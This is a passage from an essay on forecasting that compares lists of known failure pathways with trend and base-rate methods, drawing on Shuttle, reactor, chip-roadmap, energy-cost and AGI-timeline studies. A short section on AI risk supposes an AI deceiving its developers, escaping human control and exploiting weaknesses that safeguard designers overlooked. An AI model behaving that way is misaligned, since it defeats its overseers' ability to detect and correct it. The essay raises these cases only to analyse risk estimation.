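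The table compares these figures with the formal estimates that Benjamin and colleagues collected. For each estimate, the last column gives the probability of at least two losses in 135 flights if that estimate had been right for every flight.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1982, from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% to 0.009% |
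| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 | 90% |
| Managers, reported by Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009% |
| Engineers, reported by Feynman | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| NASA's first in-house assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 28% |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| Full assessments, 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 65% to 44% |

The two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure and Wiggins's, but not to choose among the others. Neither rejected figure came from a detailed fault tree, so their failure is weak evidence about lists of pathways. The full assessments fit well, but they were made with knowledge of both accidents.

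NASA later estimated the risk of each flight by applying its final model to the Shuttle as it was at the time. The estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager, told reporters that "there was no way to know at the time", according to collectSPACE. But Weatherwax had come much closer than Wiggins before either accident. Feynman described a range safety officer who had also come much closer, by looking at earlier rockets. About 1 in 25 had failed, which suggested perhaps 1 in 50 for mature rockets and 1 in 100 with great care. If the Shuttle's risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger would have been only 12%, so either NASA was lucky or its model is too pessimistic.

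Some early space calculations may instead have overestimated the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues recall that a calculation for the Apollo programme put the chance of reaching the Moon and returning safely so low that NASA largely gave up on numerical risk estimates until after Challenger. Apollo then made six landings in seven attempts and brought every crew home.

### Unknown and underappreciated risks

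Benjamin and colleagues propose a correction for risks that a calculation misses. They divide these into unknown risks, which nobody has identified, and underappreciated ones, which people have identified but rated too low. Their correction factor is

K = (probability of loss from all risks) / (probability of loss from known risks).

To estimate K for the Shuttle, they took NASA's retrospective figures as the total. They then recalculated those figures as if the two accidents had never happened, giving solid rocket failure and debris strikes the low probabilities that analysts would have assigned without the accidents. K was about 5 just before the Challenger flight and had fallen to about 3 by the 87th flight.

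Other rockets show a similar pattern. Among 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of early launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues put the initial K at about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built in a great hurry, and at 3 for the American Atlas. They put it at about 1 for the Delta, whose designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced its unreliable parts. These values are less certain than the Shuttle's because most of the rockets had no fault-tree estimates, so they had to infer the known risk from the failures themselves.

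In all these programmes, the total risk halved about every 40 flights while unknown and underappreciated risks made up most of it. Engineers found out what had gone wrong and fixed it, and the fix often protected against other dangers too. For example, after the Columbia accident, crews began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, which also revealed damage from micrometeoroids. Benjamin and colleagues treat the missing risk as a multiple of the known risk because measures against known dangers tend to reduce unknown ones as well.

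Premise 2, that the omitted share grows with the horizon, therefore fails for a stable machine whose engineers learn from each failure. It may hold again when the machine changes. After NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's external tank in the late 1990s, more debris struck the vehicle and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) finds that the risk moved in steps instead of falling smoothly, and sometimes rose because NASA traded safety margin for performance.

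For a new system, Benjamin and colleagues suggest basing K − 1, the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk, on the conditions in which people build and operate the system.

| K − 1 | Conditions | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | Mature rockets and the late Shuttle |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | Delta |
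| About 2 | New technology, with moderate time pressure or a strong priority on safety | Atlas |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Early Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Technology far beyond experience, extreme time pressure | Molniya and Soyuz |

Suppose NASA accepts at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a new spacecraft's first flight, and analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 300. If the conditions resemble those of the early Shuttle, K is 5 and the estimated total risk is 5/300, or 1 in 60, which exceeds the limit even though the calculated risk is well below it. To pass, the spacecraft would need a calculated risk of at most 1 in 500, or 0.2%. The safety margin is the difference between the 1% limit and 0.2%, which is 0.8 percentage points.

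If NASA flew the spacecraft anyway and the risk halved about every 40 flights, it would fall to 1 in 100 after about 28 flights. The chance of losing at least one crew during those 28 flights would be about 31%.

### Missing pathways or wrong probabilities

A list that needs a correction factor of 5 may still cover more than a fifth of the risk, because the factor can also correct for listed failures whose probabilities were set too low. Engineers already knew that the O-rings in the Shuttle's rockets could fail in the cold, the failure that destroyed Challenger, and that foam could damage the vehicle, as it did on Columbia's last flight. Benjamin and colleagues blame poor testing and overconfidence after earlier successes. Better probabilities for these known failures might have saved the crews, but a longer list would not have.

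The accident rate alone cannot show how much of a fault tree's error comes from missing pathways and how much from wrong probabilities for the listed ones. Suppose a fault tree gives 1 in 20,000 and the true rate is 1 in 5,000. The listed probabilities could all be right, and the list could cover a quarter of the risk. The list could also be complete, with every pathway's probability understated by a factor of 4. Or the analysts could have overstated the listed probabilities by a factor of 2, so that the list covers only an eighth of the risk.

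Tracing the cause of each accident helps, but the result depends on how broadly one describes a pathway. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. They consider Three Mile Island and Chernobyl outside the scope of existing analyses, Chernobyl because operators took harmful actions that nobody had modelled. That leaves one accident from known risks in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to WASH-1400's prediction. This suggests that the list was accurate for the risks it included but covered only a third of the total risk. Because there are only three accidents, that share doubles to two thirds if Three Mile Island counts as a small leak made worse by human error, both of which WASH-1400 had listed.

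Common causes blur the distinction further. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing independently in a given year, the chance of losing 12 together would be about 1 in 100 billion. One could call the tsunami a missing pathway, or say that the analyst multiplied probabilities under an AND gate without allowing for the failures' shared cause. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that such calculations are generally biased towards optimism, because they cannot account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that test them.

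In other cases, it is clear whether a study left out a pathway or underestimated its probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticises reactor studies for assuming that ageing causes no damage and that the vessel holding the core cannot fail, which removes whole pathways. It also says they assume that workers make fewer mistakes than experience shows, which keeps the pathway but gives it too low a probability.

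Engineers use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about what a model leaves out. Siu and colleagues say that analysts typically don't quantify it, whether it comes from deliberate limits on a study's scope or from dangers nobody knows about. Published ranges for core-damage frequency, whose upper end is often at least ten times the lower, usually reflect only uncertainty about the model's inputs. A wide range therefore doesn't mean that the analyst has allowed for missing pathways.

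### Why AI is harder to check

Reactor analysts have had few core melts to study but many failed pumps and valves. Siu and colleagues find that the failure rates used for such components generally agree with operating records, because pumps are much alike. Fault trees for AI have few such components, and nobody has a comparable record for steps such as an AI system deceiving its developers or a government failing to shut it down in time. AI systems produce many minor failures, but a correction factor based on those would have the same weakness as a Good–Turing estimate, because catastrophes may not resemble minor failures.

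AI designs also change quickly. Risk halved every 40 flights because engineers repeatedly flew similar vehicles and fixed what broke. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may have abilities the old one lacked. Some lessons will carry over, as they did from the Thor to the Delta, but new abilities may create new pathways, much as the change to the Shuttle's foam increased the danger from debris. After a large enough AI catastrophe, people may have no opportunity to fix the cause and try again.

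Finally, a person attacking or misusing an AI system, unlike a faulty valve, looks for weaknesses that the designers overlooked, and a misaligned AI might too. If defenders protect only the pathways on their list, an adversary has a reason to choose one that is missing, so leaving a pathway out can make it more likely. An adversary can also make several safeguards fail together, even if they would rarely do so by chance. The reactor estimates that Siu and colleagues discuss typically leave out security threats, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a list would predict deliberate attacks. A forecaster who multiplied an AI estimate by 5 because the Shuttle's K was 5 would be assuming that all these differences cancel out.

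## Technology forecasts from known solutions and from trends

Technology forecasters often list the ways progress can continue, much as reactor analysts list the ways a machine can fail. Here the outcome is a level of performance, such as a number of transistors on a chip, and each pathway is a technical solution that would reach it. A forecaster who knows of too few solutions will expect progress to stop too early. Forecasters can instead extend the past trend, which requires no list of solutions, but they may then overlook an obstacle. Many forecasts of both types are now old enough to check.

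### The Red Brick Wall

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he expected this to slow to every two years. To keep up this trend, known as Moore's law, the American semiconductor industry began publishing roadmaps in the early 1990s. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) replaced them in 1998. Its 2001 edition drew on 839 experts and looked 15 years ahead. Its tables set targets for each year and coloured each one by whether a solution was known: white if manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if they knew of none that they could manufacture.

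The 1999 edition warned that by 2005 a "Red Brick Wall" of such cells could stop transistors from shrinking further. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) said that the industry could reach the wall as early as 2003 and that most of the red areas lay within five years.

The compilers explained that some targets marked red would probably be met, perhaps late, by a solution nobody yet had confidence in, while others would never be met. They gave no probabilities for either outcome. They also described the solutions they named as examples, not a complete list even of those already suggested. Readers could infer an end to progress from the red wall only if they assumed that the known solutions were the only ones.

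In *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Kyu finds that the number of transistors in microprocessors almost doubled every two years from the "130 nm" generation of July 2001 to the "14 nm" generation of 2015. The 2001 roadmap had assumed that doubling would slow to once every three years.

However, the names of chip generations overstate the industry's progress. In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, Gargini (2023) uses the 1994 definition, half the distance from one line to the next in the tightest layer of the chip. By that measure, the most advanced chips of 2023 were at about 12 nm, when companies spoke of 5 nm and 3 nm. The 2001 roadmap aimed for 22 nm in 2016, with a reduction of about 30% every three years. At that rate, chips would have reached 12 nm in about 2021, so by this measure chipmakers were roughly two years behind schedule after two decades.

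Computer memory is a clearer test because the area of a memory cell is hard to exaggerate. The table compares some of the 2001 targets with later figures from Kyu and Gargini.

| Quantity | Value in 2001 | Target set in 2001 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a memory cell | 0.135 µm² | 0.0041 µm² in 2013 | 0.0047 µm² in the 2013 roadmap |
| Area of a memory cell | 0.135 µm² | 0.0019 µm² in 2016 | 0.00265 µm² in the 2017 roadmap |
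| Processor clock | 1.7 GHz | 28.8 GHz in 2016 | No more than 5–6 GHz |

The 2013 memory target was marked red in 2001. Kyu reports that engineers had a solution by 2007 and that the industry had moved past this barrier by 2013. The memory cell had shrunk 29-fold, compared with the planned 33-fold. Extending the trend was slightly optimistic for cell size, but a forecast that progress would stop at the targets marked red would have been badly wrong.

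The earlier 1994 roadmap was too cautious. It forecast the 130 nm generation for 2004, but that generation arrived in 2001. Later compilers overcorrected, and in both 2009 and 2011 they set a memory-cell target for 2017 that was half the figure in the 2017 edition. The 2011 forecast, made six years ahead, was therefore less accurate than the 2001 forecast for 2016.

### Which solutions the roadmap had missed

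The roadmap did list the changes that let transistors keep improving. A transistor's gate controls the current beneath it through a thin insulating layer. By 2001 this layer was less than 2 nm thick, and so much current leaked through it that engineers could not just keep thinning it. One change was a "high-k" insulator, which can be thicker with the same electrical effect. Another was to strain the silicon crystal so that charge moves through it faster. A third, the FinFET, raises the channel into a fin and wraps the gate around it.

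The 2001 summary lists all three as candidates. It projects a need for high-k insulators by around 2005, gives about 2007 as a possible production date for designs such as the FinFET, and includes strained layers among the issues for the years after 2007. According to Gargini, strained silicon went into manufacturing in 2003, high-k insulators with metal gates in 2007 and the FinFET in 2011. The dates were off by two to four years or more, but none of the three required a device that nobody had yet imagined. Anyone who predicted that progress would stop at the red cells was wrong because they gave immature solutions no weight.

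Lithography, the printing of patterns onto silicon with light, comes closer to a true omission. In the ITRS's *Lithography* (2001), the experts expected optical methods to last through the 65 nm generation with better masks, larger lenses and a move to light with a wavelength of 157 nm. They thought optical methods could not reach the 45 nm generation. For that generation they listed extreme ultraviolet light and electron projection, both of which required largely new equipment. Levinson (2002) was less categorical in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, where he held that the industry would need such a successor "without some invention" that significantly changed how engineers practised optical lithography.

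The invention was to put water between the lens and the silicon. The finest half-pitch that a single exposure can print is about

0.25 × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In air NA cannot exceed 1, so light of 193 nm cannot print lines finer than about 48 nm. In water NA can reach 1.35, which brings the limit down to 36 nm and puts 45 nm within reach of the older light source.

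Two years later, the ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) added liquid immersion to the techniques for extending optical lithography and put the expected end of optical methods one generation later, at 32 nm. Berniker's *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation* (2003) reported that Intel decided in May 2003 to skip the 157 nm tools on which equipment makers had spent billions. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing* counts seven major contenders, from which the industry chose immersion because it required the smallest changes to existing factories. Immersion scanners came into wide use in 2007. Extreme ultraviolet light, on the 2001 list for a generation due in 2010, entered manufacturing in 2017.

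So the 2001 list contained two entries that the industry did not adopt and one that arrived seven years late. It did not mention immersion among the ways to extend optical lithography, although the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2022) cites a patent application on it from 1999 and a research paper from 2001. The list's compilers could have found immersion by searching the research literature.

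Long development times keep such a list from going out of date quickly. According to Kyu, it typically takes 12 to 15 years to find a breakthrough and prepare it for mass production. In 2001, engineers had no manufacturable solution for the 2013 memory cell, but they had one by 2007. The underlying research is often older still, as Gargini writes that university research typically runs at least ten years ahead of the industry's needs. A well-read forecaster can therefore list many of the solutions for the next decade, but fewer of those for the decade after. Consistent with this, Semiconductor Digest's *Will new technical solutions help lithographers in the future* (2004) notes that the 2003 edition mainly narrowed the options for the near generations and added novel techniques for the later ones. This supports premise 2, that lists cover less as the horizon lengthens, at least for technologies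 that need factories. It is weaker evidence about pathways that can open within months, such as a new use for existing software.

### Where the trend broke

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. The 2001 roadmap projected that clock speed would rise from 1.7 GHz to 28.8 GHz in 15 years, or about 21% a year. It stalled instead, and Gargini puts the ceiling at 5 to 6 GHz, so the 2016 target was at least 4.8 times too high.

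The obstacle was heat. Switching a circuit uses power in proportion to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard showed that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor k leaves the heat per square centimetre unchanged. Capacitance falls by a factor of k, V² falls by k², and the clock frequency can rise by k, so each circuit uses 1/k² of the power in 1/k² of the area. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when they are meant to be off. Once the voltage stops falling, each circuit uses as much power as before at the faster clock speed, and k² times as many fit into the same area. With k² = 2, heat per square centimetre doubles every generation, or rises 32-fold over the five generations between 2001 and 2016.

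The roadmap's experts knew about the power problem. In their 2001 summary, they projected that fast processors would exceed the power limits of their packaging by a factor of 25 within 15 years, and they assigned the problem to chip designers. But they kept the roadmap's clock-speed target on trend for years. They did not count the power limit among the constraints on clock speed until the 2007 edition, when they cut the expected growth to about 8% a year.

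These figures were targets, and the compilers had warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as sure to come true. The figures are therefore weaker evidence against trend forecasting than actual predictions would be. Still, anyone who used the table to plan for 2016 would have been far more wrong about clock speeds than about memory cells.

AND and OR gates can represent both errors. A chip generation needs a solution to every one of its technical problems (an AND gate), but any of several solutions will do for each problem (an OR gate). Suppose there are ten problems with three listed solutions each, and every solution has an independent 50% chance of working. Each problem then has an 87.5% chance of being solved, and the chance of solving all ten is 26%. If every problem also has one equally promising unlisted solution, the true chance is 52%, twice the estimate.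 But if the forecaster has also overlooked an eleventh problem that engineers have only a 10% chance of solving, the true chance is 5%. The density forecasts were too low because they left out solutions, and the clock forecast was too high because the forecasters gave too little weight to a requirement.

### How the error of a trend forecast grows

The roadmap gave one number per year and no range. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how wide the range around an extended trend should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock:

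yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + μ + nₜ.

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and n is the shock, with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates μ as the average change over the past m years and extends it τ years into the future. Two errors build up. The future shocks add a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ is itself off, with a variance of σ²/m, and this error repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes σ²τ²/m. If the shocks are independent, the total is

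σ²(τ + τ²/m).

A σ of 0.15 means that a typical shock moves a technology's cost by about 15%. With that σ and 15 years of data, the typical forecast error is a factor of 1.5 after 5 years, 2.8 after 20 years and 6.2 after 40 years. For forecasts more than 15 years ahead, most of the variance comes from not knowing the underlying rate.

Farmer and Lafond tested the idea on 53 technologies by making forecasts from many past dates, using only the data up to each date, and comparing them with what followed. Shocks in successive years turned out to be correlated, so they included that correlation, which widens the forecast ranges. With that change, the spread of actual errors matched the theory well across very different technologies. However, long cost records exist mainly for technologies that succeeded well enough for someone to keep them, so the results may make trends in general look more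 reliable than they are.

The error of a trend forecast therefore grows with the horizon, as the argument about lists implies it does for forecasts from known solutions. But under the model, a cost 20 years from now is as likely to be above the median forecast as below it, whereas missing solutions always bias a forecast in the same direction.

Realistic uncertainty ranges would also have made the clock-speed forecast less of a failure. With the illustrative values above, a 15-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.82 in natural logarithms. The forecast was 28.8 GHz and the outcome was 6 GHz, which is an error of 1.57 on that scale, or a little under two standard deviations. That outcome would have been unlikely under the forecast, but not ruled out.

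### Experts and trend models on the cost of energy

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They took ranges that experts had given in surveys for the future cost of energy technologies, and ranges from statistical models that started from various past years. Some models extended the trend over time, as Farmer and Lafond do. Others used Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For six technologies, Meng and colleagues could check both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

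The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it. But for almost all the technologies, costs fell further than both methods had predicted. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, because the same subsidies and investment could have affected several of them.

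The study is also only indirect evidence about lists. An expert who gives a range for the price of solar panels may have added up the effects of particular improvements, extended a trend mentally or guessed. The experts' ranges were too narrow and too pessimistic. Overlooking solutions would produce these errors, but so would ordinary caution and overconfidence.

Forecasts of solar power's cost have the most lopsided record. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast that cost would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that climate researchers use. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall, the fastest to less than 50%, and the actual rate to about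 80%.

Part of the reason is that modellers often set a minimum cost in their forecasts. They could not see how solar panels could become cheaper than a certain price, so they assumed that they wouldn't. Actual costs then fell below several of these minimums. The International Energy Agency made a similar error about quantity in its yearly outlooks, which repeatedly showed annual installations levelling off while the real figure kept climbing. The agency presents these outlooks as scenarios under stated policies, so some of the gap reflects policies that governments adopted later.

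Some energy forecasts have been too optimistic. Reactor builders in the 1950s and 1960s expected nuclear power to become very cheap, but construction costs in the United States rose. A forecaster who relied only on the rule that energy technologies get cheaper would have been right about solar panels but wrong about reactors. The same problem arises when choosing a reference class.

### A list of inventions from 1937

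Cost curves cover technologies that already exist. To see how well people list technologies that will matter later, one can look at *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which a US government planning body, the National Resources Committee, published in 1937. The sociologist William Ogburn led the work. The report named 13 inventions likely to have wide effects soon:

- the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber, television and facsimile transmission
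- prefabricated houses, the automobile trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that climb and land steeply, and "tray agriculture", or growing crops without soil

All eight in the first group became important, some enormously so. The five in the second had smaller or more local effects, though the helicopter could count as a steep-flight aircraft on a generous reading. Eight successes out of 13 is respectable for a list of this kind.

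The 13 do not include nuclear energy, radar, the jet engine, antibiotics or the electronic computer, all of which were in use within about ten years. Nobody could have listed a nuclear reactor in 1937 except as speculation, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not discover uranium fission until December 1938. Radar existed but was a military secret. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929 and Frank Whittle had applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, so a forecaster who looked in the right place and took them seriously could have listed both. Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge therefore applies to fission but not to penicillin.

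Anyone who used the list to estimate how much technology would change warfare or medicine by 1950 would have come out far too low, even though most of the listed items were right.

### Forecasts of military technology

Kott and Perconti (2018) reach a more favourable verdict in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, several authors described the military technology they expected by about 2020. Kott and Perconti had experts use public information to grade these forecasts against what had appeared. The forecasts were quite accurate by several measures, but accuracy differed sharply between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects.

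This is evidence that people can say something useful about technology 20 years ahead. Long development times may be part of the explanation. The lead of ten years or more that Gargini reports for chip research would cover only part of a 20-year horizon, but any weapon that took longer to develop could already have been in a research programme in the 1990s. Armed forces also decide what to fund, which helps their forecasts come true.

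But grading forecasts one by one measures only how many of the listed items appeared. The 1937 report scores 8 out of 13 on that measure, yet it missed many of the important developments. A group of military forecasts could score 90% and still have missed the weapon that mattered most. To test completeness, graders would have to start from a list of the technologies that proved decisive by 2020 and check how many of them anyone had forecast. That test is more relevant to someone adding up pathways, and Kott and Perconti's result doesn't show how the forecasts would do on it.

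### When a missing solution turns up

The chip industry's trend survived where there were many substitutes and the money to develop them. When two techniques for printing finer lines, electron projection and 157 nm light, fell short, five others remained, and only one had to work. Gargini also reports that the US government put more than $400 million into nanotechnology research in 2001, other governments followed, and the total soon reached about $1 billion. Imec, a Belgian research centre, built the prototypes that an American consortium had declined to make.

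The red cells helped to direct that money. A warning that no solution exists can prompt people to find one, so the roadmap's warning may be part of why the wall never appeared. Gargini chaired the roadmap and has an interest in crediting it. Kyu is more reserved and calls the roadmaps guides for decision-making that did not specify research plans. In either case, the record covers an industry that worked hard on its listed obstacles, so it doesn't show how often obstacles are overcome when nobody is paid to remove them.

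Investment could not keep clock speeds rising in the same way. Processor makers had a strong incentive to raise them and more money than ever, but every method was limited by how much heat a package can remove at a reasonable price. Substitutes help only if they avoid that limit, and a new transistor that switches faster still produces heat each time it switches.

Much therefore depends on how narrowly the forecaster defines the outcome. From 2005 manufacturers put several slower processor cores on one chip, and later they added specialised chips such as graphics processors. According to Gargini, performance then climbed again at close to its historical rate, though only for tasks that suit such hardware. The trend in clock speed ended, but the broader trend in computing performance continued because manufacturers could raise performance without raising clock speed. Trends in AI capabilities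 may likewise continue by a different method after the one that drove them has run out.

A forecaster can ask in advance whether every known route to an outcome depends on one limited quantity. In 2001, a forecaster could tell from the formula for switching power that this was true of clock speed but not of transistor density. The test is less reliable for limits that only look physical. Experts that year considered 45 nm to be beyond optical lithography, which was right for a lens in air with 193 nm light, but they had not allowed for replacing the air.

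## What reference classes and base rates can capture

If base rates already account for surprises, as their defenders claim, forecasters could use them instead of lists of known pathways. The best support for this approach is an estimate of the natural risk of human extinction.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

One could estimate that risk by adding up asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards, but nobody could be confident that the list was complete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start instead from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction has a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). A high rate would make humanity's survival an incredible coincidence. Suppose we reject any rate that gives survival a chance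 of less than one in a million:

e^(−200,000μ) ≥ 10⁻⁶, so μ ≤ 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 per year.

If we reject extinction rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000 a year. By the same standard, the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* gives a limit of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits amount to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The true risk could be much lower than any of them.

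The calculation covers every natural cause, known or unknown, so it also limits how much risk a list can have missed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect estimates for asteroids at least 5 km wide (one every 6 million years), vast lava floods (32 million), nearby supernovae (100 million), gamma-ray bursts (170 million) and a collapse of the vacuum (over a billion). Even if every such event killed everyone, their combined extinction risk would be about 1 in 4.7 million per year. Under the limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, unlisted natural hazards can add at most a little over four times that combined risk.

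The survival record can also show that an estimate of extinction risk is too high. By one estimate, an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occurs every 17,000 years, so humans have probably lived through about a dozen. Assuming that each would have wiped out humanity gives an extinction rate five times the 1 in 87,000 limit.

One objection is that nobody could do this calculation if humanity had died out. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous that past was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can collect the data.

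Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the bias is small unless early science was practically impossible. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and they would have a record of about 1,000 years of survival, not 200,000. In a model where the step to science happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction only moves the strictest limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The results are similar if the chance rises over time or several steps are needed, as long as early success remains possible.

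The reply fails if science always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, because survival up to that point then carries no information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the pace of development varied, though making tools is much less advanced than dating fossils. The extinction rates of other mammals are better evidence, since our existence depends much less on their survival. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is equivalent to 1 in 560,000 per year, well within the main limits.

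### Dangers with a short record

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Early humans faced no nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so their survival is no evidence that these are safe. The record for nuclear weapons covers the 81 years since 1945 and, by the one-in-ten standard, rules out only extinction risks above 2.8% a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes. New weapons may add to the danger, as *Extinction of the human species* predicts that further breakthroughs will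 make even more devastating ones possible.

The natural record still helps when modern conditions make an old danger worse. Someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern life raised the risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold. The record allows no such comparison for an AI that escapes human control, because that risk has no ancient counterpart.

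A top-down estimate therefore covers an unlisted pathway only if similar pathways were present in the past cases. The survival record covers an unknown type of asteroid but not an unknown type of AI failure. A record of how earlier technologies went wrong would cover some AI failures, if AI surprises people in similar ways.

When the hazard is rising, a base rate can underestimate the risk more than a list does. In the earlier model where new pathways keep opening, the total hazard is 0.05 per decade today and rises by 0.02 every decade. If it rose at the same pace from zero over the past 25 years, it averaged 0.025 per decade. A forecaster who knew that average exactly and applied it to the next five decades would estimate a 12% chance of the outcome. A complete list of today's pathways would give 22%, and the true figure is 39%. Extrapolating the rise would give the right answer, but there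 is a 94% chance that the outcome never occurred in those 25 years, in which case the forecaster would see no trend to extrapolate.

### Estimating the chance of a first success

If an event has never happened, its past frequency is zero, but that does not make it impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After n trials with s successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

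(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from assuming at the start that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Researchers had tried to build AGI for 64 years, from 1956 to 2020, without success. The rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year, and a chance of 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036.

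Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which Davidson considers far too high. Counting one trial a month instead of one a year raises the ten-year chance to 99%.

A "semi-informative prior" replaces the 50% with a figure based on similar projects. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is 1/(N + n/v). Here v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. With N = 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success.

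Davidson uses four reference classes to choose N. The last column gives the resulting chance of AGI by 2036 when each year since 1956 counts as one trial.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, to avoid predicting too many breakthroughs | At most 9% |
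| Technologies that transform work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson finds the first class the most informative and the last the least, and settles on 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. This treats each year as a trial. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, the central estimate doubles to 8%, because the field is growing unusually fast. If it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate is 15%. After weighing these versions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrives at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

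The method doesn't name any technique for building AGI, so it cannot omit one. But it ignores evidence of how close researchers are. In 2021, Davidson thought this made near-term estimates too high, because the best systems still fell far short of AGI. He calculated that if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% should fall to 4.6%, because the method counts each year without AGI as a failure, even if progress was rapid.

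By 2026, the evidence left out of the 2021 figures pointed to faster progress. The trend models and prediction markets that Sarma and colleagues review have a central estimate in the 2030s. In his recent work, Davidson takes seriously the possibility of much faster progress. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a September 2026 article on why data shortages will slow, but not prevent, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The 2021 figures are still a useful starting point for someone who knows nothing about recent AI systems, but a forecaster who knows about them should move a long way from it.

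### Choosing what to count

Davidson's results also depend on when the trials begin. With a 1/100 chance in the first year, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 12% if serious work began in 2000 and 8.9% if it began in 1956. It falls to 0.22% if the trials start in 5000 BC, a date one could choose because people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson objects that an ancient year saw much less technical progress than a modern one. Weighting each year by its progress raises the 0.22% to 5%.

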